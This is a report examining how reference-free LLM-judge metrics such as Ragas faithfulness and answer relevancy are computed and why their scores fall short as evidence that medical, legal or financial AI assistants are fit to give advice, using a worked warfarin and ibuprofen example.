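# Reference-free automated metrics as evidence that AI assistants are fit to give medical, legal and financial advice

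## What reference-free scores are and why they are offered as proof of fitness

Patients, bank customers, doctors, lawyers and analysts now ask questions of AI systems built on large language models, or use them to summarise documents. This report calls any such system an *assistant*, whether a professional or a member of the public reads its output. Before an assistant goes into service, its developer has to give a hospital, a bank's risk committee or a regulator evidence of its *fitness for use*, meaning that it is safe and adequate for a stated task, user group and level of supervision. These conditions matter because an assistant that suits a pharmacist who checks each answer may be unsuitable for a patient alone at home.

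The most direct evidence that an assistant is fit to give advice is *expert review*, in which qualified clinicians, lawyers or finance professionals assess its outputs. Many developers also report cheaper scores that a second language model assigns to the answers, often without a correct answer written by an expert for comparison. These scores have names such as faithfulness and relevancy, usually run from 0 to 1, and look much like exam marks. How much they show about the quality of advice is open to doubt, including among people who use them.

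### How an answer gets a score

Many of these assistants use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The system first searches a collection of documents, such as clinical guidelines or statutes, for passages relevant to the question. A language model then uses these passages to answer the question. This compensates for language models' lack of information about events after their training and their tendency to get rarely mentioned facts wrong. An evaluator can also check the answer against the passages.

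A *reference-based metric* compares the assistant's answer with an expert's answer or list of required points. A *reference-free metric* uses only the question, the source text and the assistant's answer. The most common are *faithfulness*, the share of an answer's statements that the source text supports, and *answer relevancy*, which reflects how closely an answer, true or false, addresses the question. The *summary score* rates how accurately and completely a summary represents its source.

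A language model that scores answers is called a *judge*. A metric that uses a judge can still be reference-based. BridgeWise, a company that sells AI investment analysis, uses a judge to score its model's answers, but AWS's *BridgeWise builds responsible AI in FSI with Amazon Bedrock* describes a judge prompt that includes the expected answer.

Without a reference answer, a judge can miss a dangerous omission. Suppose a patient says they take warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and asks how to treat back pain with ibuprofen. The system retrieves a leaflet that gives only general ibuprofen doses and doesn't mention warfarin. The assistant replies that adults can take 200 to 400 mg up to three times a day, with food. Those are ordinary adult doses for short-term use, but the reply is dangerous for this patient. Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding and also interferes with clotting, so the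 usual advice is to avoid combining it with warfarin unless a doctor has agreed to it. A pharmacist writing the reference answer would put that warning first. Without that answer, the judge has only the patient's message, the leaflet and the reply, and the leaflet supports everything in the reply.

### Why developers turned to judges

Reference-free scores are offered mainly because they save expert time. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used judges on clinical or healthcare tasks. It calls expert annotation the gold standard, but says it is slow and expensive, which limits how many outputs anyone can evaluate. The London Stock Exchange Group gives the same reason for finance in *Judging AI with AI*. At BridgeWise, specialists used to spend days reading thousands of question-and-answer pairs. According to AWS, the judge cut an evaluation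 from four human days to three hours. The specialists now check a sample to catch drift in the judge.

Speed also matters because language-model systems can change faster than people can approve them. *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes this problem from work with one of the world's five largest banks. The bank's approval process took weeks and dated from when it handled credit models that changed twice a year. Developers of language-model systems swap prompts, models and search components far more often, so by the time a manual approval arrived, the system it covered often no longer existed.

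The automated metrics that predate LLM judges are poorly suited to scoring advice. BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the two texts. All three normally need a reference. They are also poor at detecting differences in meaning. For example, "take ibuprofen with warfarin" and "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" give opposite advice but differ by only two words. Li and colleagues object that such metrics measure similarity of wording and don't test medical correctness. *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* reports gains on all three metrics when an assistant used retrieval, but warns that they do not fully capture clinical appropriateness. Clinicians also rated the answers in that study.

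A legal question may have no single correct answer to compare an AI's answer with. Relativity, which makes software for searching legal documents, gives this as a reason for evaluating its aiR Assist product differently from a search engine. aiR Assist writes an analysis across many documents, and counting the correctly retrieved documents would not show whether the analysis had left out an exception that governs a finding.

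The Ragas toolkit made reference-free scoring easy to adopt. Es, James and colleagues presented it in *Ragas* (2023) on the premise that people building a RAG system usually have no reference answers. They proposed three metrics, all computed by prompting a model of the GPT-3.5 generation: faithfulness, answer relevance, and context relevance, which measures how focused the retrieved passages are. *All for law and law for all* (2025), a study of legal research assistants, reports that they later judged context relevance unhelpful. Early results for LLM judges in general were encouraging. *Automated Call for Action* (2026), which describes a screening system for environmental law enforcement, cites the best-known one: GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in open-ended chat more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That result is old, and it concerned chat in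 which nobody's treatment or savings depended on the answer. The more recent healthcare studies that Li and colleagues collected often show moderate to strong alignment with experts, but the alignment varies widely between tasks.

*Bypassing Document Ingestion* (March 2026), a paper on financial question answering, describes Ragas as gradually becoming a standard in industry and research. Es and colleagues, who created Ragas, call its scores "proxies for correctness" and recommend it mainly because it shortens the cycle of building, testing and adjusting a system. A rough proxy is good enough for a developer comparing two versions of a system. Evidence that an assistant is fit to advise patients has to meet a much higher standard, yet the same scores are now often offered as that evidence.

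### Scores presented as evidence

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built an assistant that answers questions from 300 guidelines of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). On 70 test questions, the version running on OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% for faithfulness. They conclude in the abstract that the study establishes RAG as "an effective, reliable, and scalable approach for applying generative AI in healthcare".

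That conclusion also rests on ratings by seven National Health Service clinicians, who assessed answers to the same questions and gave the o4-mini version 96.6% for accuracy. But they marked an average of three of its 70 answers as unsafe, compared with one for the GPT-4.1 version, whose faithfulness score was almost identical at 99.3%. Most of the unsafe answers had left something out, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. Lewis and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the lack of a completeness metric in Ragas, and they want a clinician to keep checking the assistant's answers. Despite its confident abstract, the paper therefore provides some of the best evidence against treating a faithfulness score as a safety score.

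*A self-correcting Agentic Graph RAG for clinical decision support in hepatology* (Hu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument for a liver-disease assistant. The abstract reports scores of 0.94 for faithfulness, 0.91 for answer relevancy and 0.92 for a retrieval measure, and presents them as evidence of the system's potential as a "robust, next-generation intelligent clinical decision support tool". The test had 30 questions. Two liver specialists, who had helped to build the question set, also rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them, and gave this system's answers 4.9 out of 5 for safety. The system ran on a 2023 version of GPT-4, so its performance is only of historical interest, but this form of argument is still in use.

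The legal example has no expert ratings. In *Navigating Global AI Regulation*, Ford, Rane and Leavy (2026) describe an assistant for policymakers, legal professionals and researchers that answers questions from 242 regulatory documents. In the abstract, they claim "strong performance across both single-entity and multi-jurisdictional questions" based on scores of 0.87 for faithfulness and 0.84 for answer relevancy over 50 questions. They treat faithfulness above 0.8 as strong without saying where that threshold comes from. Later in the paper, they concede that Ragas "measures grounding but not legal correctness or real-world utility", and report that an evaluation with legal researchers and policy analysts is under way.

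None of these papers declares its assistant ready for unsupervised use. De Jesus's pipeline for banks comes closer to doing so, because it passes or fails a release on its scores. One of the systems under test drafts updates for investment clients. To pass, it needs at least 80% on groundedness (a judge's rating of whether the evidence supports the answer, similar to faithfulness), no prohibited phrases such as "guaranteed returns", correct use of its tools, and at least 70% for completeness. None of these checks compares the substance of the draft with an expert's version. De Jesus writes that "nothing here issues a certificate" and leaves legal review, independent validation and final sign-off to people. Ranil Boteju, chief data and analytics officer at Lloyds Banking Group, similarly expects humans to remain in the loop. In Computer Weekly's *Using AI agents as judges in GenAI workflows*,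 he recommends having other models score an assistant's output as a double-check against bad advice to customers.

Guidance for developers can be less careful. An undated NVIDIA tutorial on evaluating medical RAG lists feedback from healthcare professionals among the things a proper evaluation needs, and says its pipeline "addresses all these points". But the pipeline involves no healthcare professionals. Its code uses language models to generate ten test questions, leaves the column for correct answers blank, and uses a small Llama model from 2024 as the judge.

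### From score to fitness in four steps

Anyone who offers a reference-free score as evidence of fitness relies on an inference with four steps, usually unstated:

1. The score measures the property it is named after.
2. The judge's verdict matches the one an expert would give on the same item.
3. An answer with that property is correct and complete advice.
4. Good answers to the test questions imply safe use in practice.

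Each step can fail while the other three hold, and evidence for one does nothing for the rest.

The names of these scores can mislead. De Jesus acknowledges that the "completeness" score in the bank pipeline measures an answer's length and formatting. Hu and colleagues describe "context recall" as the extent to which an answer uses all the relevant information that the system retrieved. But the formula they print is the share of retrieved sentences that bear on the question, which Es and colleagues call context relevance. That formula doesn't depend on the answer, so a score of 0.92 calculated by it describes the search results, not the thoroughness of the answers.

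Even when a metric's name accurately describes what it measures, the judge may still score an item wrongly. The lowest-scoring answer from the o4-mini version of the NICE assistant was correct about when clinicians should order a further thyroid test. The judge marked part of it as unsupported because it misread the guideline's indentation and took an instruction covering adults and children to apply only to children. Es and colleagues checked their metrics against human judgements, but they used questions drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages and two annotators whose stated qualification was fluent English. A hospital can infer rather little from that check about how well the metrics would agree with its own clinicians.

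Sometimes it is hard to tell which step has failed. In one ten-question run of the bank pipeline, Anthropic's Claude Haiku scored 97% on groundedness but only 60% on numerical accuracy, which a script checks against known answers. De Jesus infers that the model reads the evidence faithfully but is bad at arithmetic. If so, the groundedness score was accurate, but it did not show that the advice was correct. However, a company's accounts don't support a miscalculated ratio either, so a strict judge should arguably have marked it down. This judge may have missed such errors, although it did catch invented capital-spending figures on another occasion. Someone with financial training would have to read the ten answers to find out.

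In the warfarin example, the faithfulness score does measure faithfulness, and a pharmacist asked only whether the leaflet supports the reply would agree with the judge that it does. The inference fails at the third step, because a reply can be faithful to its source and still be bad advice. The source may omit the point that matters, as the leaflet does. It may also be the wrong source. *Automated Call for Action* notes that a report citing a wrongly retrieved permit condition can still count as faithful. Or the source may contain a mistake, and the assistant still gets full marks for faithfulness when it repeats it.

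Even if every test answer is good, the assistant may still fail in use, because test questions tend to be tidier than the ones people ask. Each of the 70 NICE questions had its answer in a single guideline, whereas real queries often draw on several. Lewis and colleagues also did not test whether the assistant declines to answer when no guideline applies. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, which describes independent tests of the Singapore Academy of Law's research assistant, reports that small changes in how someone frames a legal question can change the correct answer. It also warns that general-purpose test pipelines miss failures that a legal expert would spot at once. A developer could add the warfarin question to the test set and correct the assistant until it gives the warning every time, and the assistant could still omit the warning when a patient writes "blood thinner" or mentions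 only the back pain.

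## How a faithfulness score is computed and what it cannot see

To compute a faithfulness score, a judge splits the assistant's answer into separate statements and checks each one against the source text. The procedure does not account for how much harm a statement that fails this check could do, and it can lose important conditions.

### The Ragas procedure

The Ragas toolkit computes the score with two prompts. In the version that Es and colleagues published in 2023, the first prompt gives the judge the question and the answer and asks for one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. The second gives the judge the retrieved text and the list of statements. For each statement, the judge explains briefly whether the text supports it and then answers yes or no. If |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the judge accepts, the score is

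F = |V| / |S|

The toolkit's current documentation, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, keeps this formula and illustrates it with an answer about Albert Einstein. The answer says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879, but the source text gives the date as 14 March. The judge accepts the statement about the birthplace and rejects the one about the date, so the score is 1/2 = 0.5.

In the original test of the procedure, ChatGPT answered each of the 50 Wikipedia questions twice, once with the relevant text and once without it. Annotators chose the more faithful answer in each pair, and the Ragas score matched their choice 95% of the time. Asking the model for a mark out of ten matched it only 72% of the time, which is a fair argument for splitting answers into statements. But the test was easy, because telling an answer based on a page from one written from memory is much easier than deciding whether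 a leaflet supports a particular dose. The result also dates from 2023, so it is only of historical interest.

### Scoring the warfarin reply

The ibuprofen reply to the patient on warfarin breaks down into three statements: adults can take 200 to 400 mg, they can take it up to three times a day, and they should take it with food. The leaflet supports all three, so the dangerous reply scores 3/3 = 1.0.

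Now suppose the reply opens with "Yes". The first Ragas prompt includes the patient's question, so the judge can expand that one word into the statement that this patient, who takes warfarin, may take ibuprofen. The leaflet doesn't support that, and the score falls to 3/4, or 0.75. The new statement could put the patient in hospital, but it lowers the score by the same amount as an unsupported "with food" would have. If the assistant added two more correct details from the leaflet, the score would rise to 5/6, or 0.83, which is above the 0.8 that Ford, Rane and Leavy treated as strong for their legal assistant.

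A careful pharmacist might write that the patient should not take ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed, because with warfarin it can cause serious bleeding. The leaflet contains neither the instruction nor the reason, so this reply scores 0/2 = 0, lower than either version, even though it is the safe answer.

The score also depends on how finely the judge splits the answer, which the formula doesn't specify. A judge that kept the dosing advice as one statement would give the "Yes" reply 1/2 instead of 3/4. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) applied several splitting methods to the same 300 medical answers. One produced about 29 statements per answer on average and another about 4.

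### Other scores with similar names

Other toolkits use different rules for accepting statements. DeepEval's *Faithfulness* also divides accepted statements by all statements, but it accepts any statement that does not contradict the source. By default, it accepts ambiguous statements too. The leaflet doesn't mention warfarin, so nothing in it contradicts the claim that this patient may take ibuprofen, and the "Yes" reply scores 1.0. DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent about this, because its FAQ says the metric rewards only claims that the source supports.

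In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) tested an assistant on 250 biomedical questions with five search methods and scored the answers using DeepEval. Faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 for all five. It rose to 0.978 when the assistant answered with no source text, because the looser rule penalises only contradictions and there was nothing to contradict. Bal and Puhan call this an artefact and warn against reporting faithfulness alone. Their judge was GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, but a better judge would not remove the problem, because it comes from how the metric defines faithfulness.

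*Groundedness* scores usually skip the splitting step and rate the answer as a whole. The version in Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* uses two differently worded prompts to get two ratings of 0 (not grounded), 1 (partly grounded) or 2 (fully grounded), then halves the ratings and averages them. It takes less computation than faithfulness but doesn't show the developer which statement failed. Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge* returns a single yes or no for the whole answer. Databricks also offers both Ragas scores as separate options in its *RAGAS scorers*, so its customers can report quite different numbers for the same answer.

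The table shows what each rule gives for the warfarin reply if the judge makes no mistakes.

| Score | Rule | Reply without "Yes" | Reply with "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | Share of statements that the source supports | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| DeepEval faithfulness | Share of statements that the source does not contradict | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ragas response groundedness | Average of two ratings of the whole answer | 1.0 | 0.5 |
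| Databricks groundedness | One verdict on the whole answer | Yes | No |

The Databricks rule is the strictest, since one unsupported statement should fail the entire reply. But even that rule passes the original reply.

Some variants replace the large judge with a smaller model trained to test whether one text supports another. Ragas can use HHEM-2.1-Open, a free classifier from Vectara, for its checking step, while a large model still writes the statements. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists this version beside the standard one. DeepEval has a similar option with a model called Jev, which gives a probability for each statement. A probability above 0.65 counts as truthful, one below 0.35 as contradictory, and anything between as borderline. These models cost less to run, and a good one may make fewer mistakes than a general-purpose judge, but they still compare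 the answer with the same leaflet.

A few sources depart further from the original meaning of "faithfulness". The "faithfulness" prompt in *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (2025) has the judge accept statements that agree with an expert answer or with established medical knowledge, so it tests correctness instead. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* describes the score as contradicting statements divided by all statements, which, taken literally, would make 0 the best result. A hospital or bank therefore needs to see the formula and the judge's prompt to interpret a faithfulness score.

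### Supported statements can be wrong

Language models will follow a source even when its claims are implausible. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 203 questions about whether a treatment works, together with reports of the clinical trials that answer them. Throughout the questions and reports, they replaced the real treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas.

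Without the trial reports, the models were more likely to answer that the effect was uncertain. Given the doctored reports, they mostly drew the conclusion experts had drawn about the real treatment. A prompt that urged scepticism helped only a little. Even then, swapping the real treatment for a false one raised the rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. Newer models may be more suspicious. Mo and colleagues did not calculate Ragas scores, but an answer that accurately reports a trial in which heroin helped patients would get full marks, while one that objects to the trial on medical grounds would lose marks.

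When ordinary sources are unreliable, it is usually because they are outdated or contradict each other. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) examines what happens when medical assistants retrieve such material, using documents from Australia's medicines regulator and abstracts from the PubMed database. An old abstract supports the statements that an assistant takes from it, even if later research has overturned them. The same is true of a repealed section of a statute, or a tax guide written before an allowance changed in April. When two retrieved passages disagree, each can support a different statement, so an answer that mixes incompatible advice may still score 1.0.

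Correct statements can also lack support. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), an expert evaluation of medical assistants, traced each statement to a relevant passage, an irrelevant passage, a source the model had generated itself, or no source. It found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often wrote accurate statements while citing passages that had little to do with them. A strict faithfulness judge would reject many of these statements, which is reasonable if the aim is to let readers check the answer against its sources. But neither a low score nor a high one establishes whether the advice is correct.

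### Conditions get lost

Professional advice is full of conditions, such as "unless you are pregnant" or "if the contract predates the Act". Splitting an answer into short statements can remove them before the judge checks anything. *ASTRID* (He, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an assistant for patients recovering from cataract surgery. A patient asked about blurred vision, and the assistant copied its source word for word. The source says that patients with a standard lens may have blurred reading vision, which is normal if no other part of their vision is blurry. One statement Ragas extracted was that blurriness in reading vision is normal, with no conditions attached. Another was advice to have worsening vision checked, which appears in neither the answer nor the source. The text to be scored therefore differed from what the patient had heard.

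Huang and colleagues counted such errors using FActScore, an older method that also splits answers and checks the pieces, with GPT-4o-mini doing the splitting. They considered only 14 of the 75 resulting statements valid. Seventeen had lost a condition or modifier, 21 were impossible to verify and 7 added something that was not in the original sentence (a statement could have several faults). With a prompt written for medical answers, the same model produced 39 statements, 28 of them valid. These counts come from three answers and a 2024 model, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems, but they show that the instructions for splitting can matter a great deal.

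One remedy is to check whether each statement, read alone, means the same as it did in the answer. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) uses a judge to do this. Another is to keep the conditions attached to each claim. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores each claim as a short core with separate qualifiers. For a sentence about the population of France, the core is the figure of 64.5 million, and the qualifiers are the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. The core and each qualifier count as one unit in the score. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with five open-weight judges, the scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91. Two existing methods reached 0.86 to 0.90 on the same biographies, so the improvement is small.

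Errors that matter little in a biography can also be serious in advice. Liu and colleagues think it unfair to reject a whole claim over one wrong modifier, which is reasonable for an account of a footballer's career. In a prescription, the modifier may be the most important part. An assistant that wrote "safe with warfarin" where the source had "unsafe with warfarin" would lose credit for one unit and keep it for the rest of the sentence.

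Sometimes the assistant omits a condition given in the source, and the judge has to detect the omission. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested assistants on questions about immigration, university admissions and software, using source texts that often covered only part of the question. When told to use only the source, the models mostly stopped inventing facts but still overstated the source's claims. For example, when the source text was that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, the answer was that the required score is 6.5. An applicant to one of the other programmes could prepare for the wrong score.

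Mohammadi's judges gave different rates for how often this happened. In answers by Claude Haiku 4.5, a judge running on the same model flagged an added or strengthened claim in 2% of the parts that the source covered, while a judge running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, flagged 17%. Mohammadi also labelled a sample of 30 parts without seeing the judges' verdicts. Agreement with those labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect), was 0.52 for the Haiku judge and 0.61 for the Sonnet judge. Mohammadi was the only labeller and had written the rules, yet some of the disagreements turned out to be Mohammadi's own mistakes, so even a person who knows the rules well can find it hard to say when a paraphrase has become an overstatement.

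### Every error weighs the same

The standard faithfulness formula doesn't give more weight to dangerous statements, although a faithfulness score could. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) comes closer by separately detecting safety-critical errors, which general-purpose tools don't report. It reports faithfulness scores comparable to those of Ragas. It checks claims, including those linking drugs to diseases or side effects, against both the retrieved text and a database of biomedical relationships.

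Counting dangerous statements separately keeps them from being hidden by an average. If 99 answers score 1.0 and the "Yes" reply scores 0.75, the mean is 0.9975, and a risk committee that looks only at the mean has no reason to examine the "Yes" reply. But the count would miss the original warfarin reply, because that reply omits a warning and contains no dangerous statement.

### Sympathy and follow-up questions

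A good answer can also get a lower faithfulness score because it includes polite remarks. Another cataract patient in the ASTRID study complained of an uncomfortable eye. The assistant said it was sorry to hear that, recommended eye drops and asked whether the patient had other concerns. Ragas turned the closing question into the statement "User may have other concerns", which a leaflet about eye drops could not support.

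He and colleagues designed *conversational faithfulness* to avoid this penalty. The judge first sorts the sentences of an answer into those that contain information and those that don't. It then checks only the first group against the source. If N sentences contain information and the source supports Y of them, the score is

CF = Y / N

An answer with no informative sentences scores 1. The full formula gives 0 when the judge returns more verdicts than there are sentences to check. The judge checks the assistant's sentences without rewriting them, which keeps their conditions intact. It uses the answer and the source text but not the patient's question, because a false assumption in the question can otherwise end up in the statements.

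A judge that doesn't see the question can miss a claim made in a short reply. He and colleagues themselves show that a reply such as "Yes, that would be ok" makes sense only beside the question. If the warfarin reply were "Yes" followed by a sentence about doses, the judge might well discard the "Yes" as empty and check only the doses, and the score would go back up to 1.0. Ragas, which uses the question, has a better chance of catching the dangerous claim.

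To test the new definition, He and colleagues took 102 questions from telephone calls between an automated assistant and 120 cataract patients at two UK hospitals. Three language models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered them using a knowledge base that two eye surgeons helped prepare. The researchers kept the 206 answers with conversational elements. Two annotators judged whether each answer was faithful to its source, using their own understanding of the word. The researchers call this *perceived faithfulness*. They selected 74 answers the annotators judged faithful and 74 they judged unfaithful, and added 90 answers to questions outside the assistant's scope.

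Two labellers then scored all 238 answers by hand under both definitions. One measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen faithful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing would give 0.5. Conversational faithfulness had an AUC of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.90 with perceived faithfulness. The older definition, modelled on Ragas, had an AUC of 0.83 and a correlation of 0.57.

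This is good evidence that ignoring small talk brings the definition closer to what people mean by faithful. The comparison somewhat favours the new definition, because He and colleagues had kept only those answers to patients' questions in which the answer itself contained conversational elements. People assigned the scores, so the figures of 0.98 and 0.90 describe the definition as carefully applied by people, not an automated metric.

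When He and colleagues asked eight language models to apply the definition, the results were much weaker. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the human labels 72% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama 3 8B. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well do better. But a developer who cites the AUC of 0.98 to support an automated score still has to show how accurately the chosen judge applies the definition.

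### Predicting harm

Unlike most work on these metrics, ASTRID tested whether the scores could predict harm. Two eye surgeons rated 132 answers for harmfulness, helpfulness and inappropriate content. ASTRID then used four simple classifiers to predict these ratings from conversational faithfulness, a measure of the retrieved text's relevance, a measure of whether the assistant had refused to answer, and whether the question was within the assistant's remit. The classifiers' average F1 was 0.84 for harmful answers and 0.08 for answers that were only slightly inappropriate. F1 combines the share of the answers in a category that a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

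The harm result comes from a test set of only about 23 answers (17.5% of 132), so a single answer changes a classifier's accuracy by more than four percentage points. The classifiers' input scores also appear to have come from human labellers, so the result doesn't show how well a fully automated pipeline would do.

The way the harmful answers were produced is a bigger problem. The surgeons found most of the assistant's original answers harmless, which left too few harmful ones to learn from. He and colleagues therefore had a clinician write potentially harmful, unhelpful or inappropriate replies and substituted them for some of the originals. A reply written to be harmful is likely to contradict the source or add to it, which a faithfulness score should catch. The warfarin reply does neither, so the ASTRID result gives little reason to think the classifiers would flag it.

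### Tests with newer judges

Better judges have made some of these checks more accurate. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to compute Ragas faithfulness for 50 general-knowledge questions and compared the scores with those of two human annotators. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at more than 0.77, while the annotators' scores correlated with each other at 0.96. The judge's average score was 0.02 higher than one annotator's and 0.06 higher than the other's. However, none of the questions involved medical, legal or financial advice, and a correlation over 50 items does not show which errors the judge missed.

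Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, note that several earlier studies found language models too lenient in judging whether a text is faithful. They combine several metrics and use human ratings to set the weight of each. The combined metric matched human ratings better than the individual metrics did, but most of its components need a reference answer, so it isn't much help to a developer without one.

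The Ragas score can also be too low, even with a recent judge. In October 2026, Mohammadi ran it on 20 answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Mohammadi had found no unsupported claims in five of them, but all 20 scored below 1, and no cut-off separated the good answers from the bad. Ragas had counted advice, calculations from figures in the source and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Mohammadi doesn't regard this as a defect in Ragas, which measures only whether an answer stays within its source. But patients need an assistant to admit when its leaflet lacks the information, and here that admission lowered the score.

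Changing the judge can change which assistant looks better. Mohammadi compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on how often they answered from the source when they could and held back when they couldn't. The comparison used Mohammadi's own scoring rules, and the prompt did not tell either model to stay within the source. Haiku scored 10 percentage points higher than Llama when Haiku itself was the judge. When Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, Llama scored 2 points higher, a difference too small to show which model was better.

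## How an answer relevancy score is computed and what it cannot see

Answer relevancy compares an answer with the question. Most versions need only these two and not the source text, so developers can run them on live conversations as well as test sets. *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from Langfuse, which makes a monitoring tool, suggests scoring 5 to 10% of live traffic this way.

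### Guessing the question from the answer

The Ragas toolkit works backwards from the answer. According to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, if an answer addresses the question properly, the question can probably be reconstructed from the answer alone. The judge therefore reads the answer and writes several questions it would fit, three by default. An embedding model then turns these questions and the user's real question into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the average cosine similarity between the real question and the generated ones:

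AR = (1/N) × Σ cos(Eᵢ, E₀)

Here N is the number of generated questions, Eᵢ is the vector of the i-th of these, and E₀ is the vector of the real question. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. It can in theory fall to −1, but scores usually lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the patient on warfarin writes, "I take warfarin. How should I take ibuprofen for my back pain?" The assistant gives the usual adult dose, to be taken with food. From that reply, the judge might write these questions (the similarities are invented):

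- "How much ibuprofen can an adult take?" (0.80)
- "How often can adults take ibuprofen?" (0.76)
- "Should I take ibuprofen with food?" (0.72)

The score is (0.80 + 0.76 + 0.72) / 3 = 0.76. None of the three questions mentions warfarin, which probably lowers the similarities a little. But none mentions back pain either, and the formula gives no extra weight to the warfarin omission.

A score of 0.76 is also hard to judge. In Ragas' own example, a correct and complete answer about the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.917, not 1. Scores depend on the embedding model, so a pass mark chosen for one model may not suit another.

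### Counting relevant statements

DeepEval counts statements for relevancy as it does for faithfulness, and the score is the share that are relevant to the question. All three statements in the warfarin reply concern how to take ibuprofen, so it scores 3/3 = 1.0. The missing warning can't lower the score, because the formula counts only what the answer contains. Mastra's *Answer Relevancy* adds an "unsure" verdict, which counts as 0.3 of a statement by default. If the judge marked "with food" as "unsure", the reply would score (2 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.77.

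In other tools, the judge gives a single verdict on the whole answer. Langfuse's judge outputs yes or no, while the judge in Strands Agents' *Response Relevance Evaluator* outputs one of five ratings between 0 and 1.

These rules can give the same incomplete answer scores ranging from 0 to 1. Ragas' documentation gives the example of a user who asks where France is and what its capital is, and is told only that France is in western Europe. The judge can reconstruct only the first half of the question, so the Ragas score falls. DeepEval's formula gives 1/1 = 1.0, Strands Agents' scale gives 0.5 for a partial answer, and Langfuse's rule gives 0. But even Langfuse's rule would probably pass the warfarin reply, because the patient asked only how to take ibuprofen and the reply answers that.

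A judge can also misapply its rule. In Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM as a judge RAG triad metrics*, a judge labelled only 66% of the relevant answers as relevant, though 99% of its "relevant" labels were correct. The test used general questions, and newer judges may do better.

### Scoring the retrieved passages

Developers often report a separate relevance score for the retrieved passages. The 2023 Ragas formula calculates this as the share of retrieved sentences that bear on the question, which favors short sources. For a question about dosing, a ten-sentence leaflet with five relevant sentences scores 0.5. A 40-sentence leaflet with the same five plus one relevant warning about warfarin scores 6/40 = 0.15.

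Ragas has since replaced this formula with the method it uses for groundedness, which averages two ratings of the passages as a whole. The short leaflet might well get the top rating both times, for a score of 1.0. In the ASTRID study, He and colleagues use a single yes or no instead, because a patient's question may need several pieces of information and they did not want to penalise the system for fetching extra passages.

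None of these scores shows whether the system failed to retrieve a vital passage from the database. *Context recall* is meant to measure this, but Ragas calculates it from the claims in a reference answer, which someone has to write first.

Judges also seem to rate passages less reliably than answers. *ragR* (2026) adapts the Ragas metrics to the programming language R and compares the resulting scores with two people's scores on three document collections. The scores generally matched, but less well for *context precision*, which measures how many of the retrieved passages are relevant and how highly the search ranked them. In Snowflake's benchmark, only 51% of the passages that the judge labeled relevant were relevant.

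### False answers

Ragas' documentation says that answer relevancy does not evaluate factual accuracy. This is because the method turns an answer back into a question, which removes the part that could be false. "The first Super Bowl was in 1967" and "The first Super Bowl was in 1976" both produce the question "When was the first Super Bowl?", so they should score about the same. If an AI legal assistant told a client that they had six years to sue when they had six months, its score would be almost the same as for the correct answer.

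The same goes for the warfarin patient. "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with warfarin" and "No, don't take ibuprofen with warfarin" both suggest the question "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" Both would probably score higher than the original reply's 0.76, because they mention warfarin, as the patient's message does, and the original reply doesn't.

Developers usually report relevancy alongside faithfulness, and each metric catches some errors that the other misses. A faithfulness judge should catch the wrong Super Bowl date if the source gives the right one. But the original warfarin reply still gets a perfect faithfulness score and a respectable relevancy score. The OECD lists answer relevancy in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and calls it crucial for improving RAG responses, but the metric can help improve responses without showing that they are true.

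### Correct refusals

An assistant should sometimes decline to answer, but current libraries generally give it no credit for doing so. The 2023 Ragas paper has no special rule for refusals. In later versions of Ragas, the judge also marks whether an answer is noncommittal, which a copy of the prompt in GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy* defines as "evasive, vague, or ambiguous", with "I don't know" as an example. According to Langfuse, Ragas gives such answers a score of 0. Ragas' documentation page for the metric doesn't mention this, so a developer may not realise why a cautious assistant scores badly.

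NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which reproduces the Ragas method, sets the score to 0 only if the judge marks the answer noncommittal every time it generates a question. If the judge does so only two times out of three, the answer keeps its average similarity as its score. A refusal that repeats the words of the question could therefore go from 0 to 0.7 because of one inconsistent mark.

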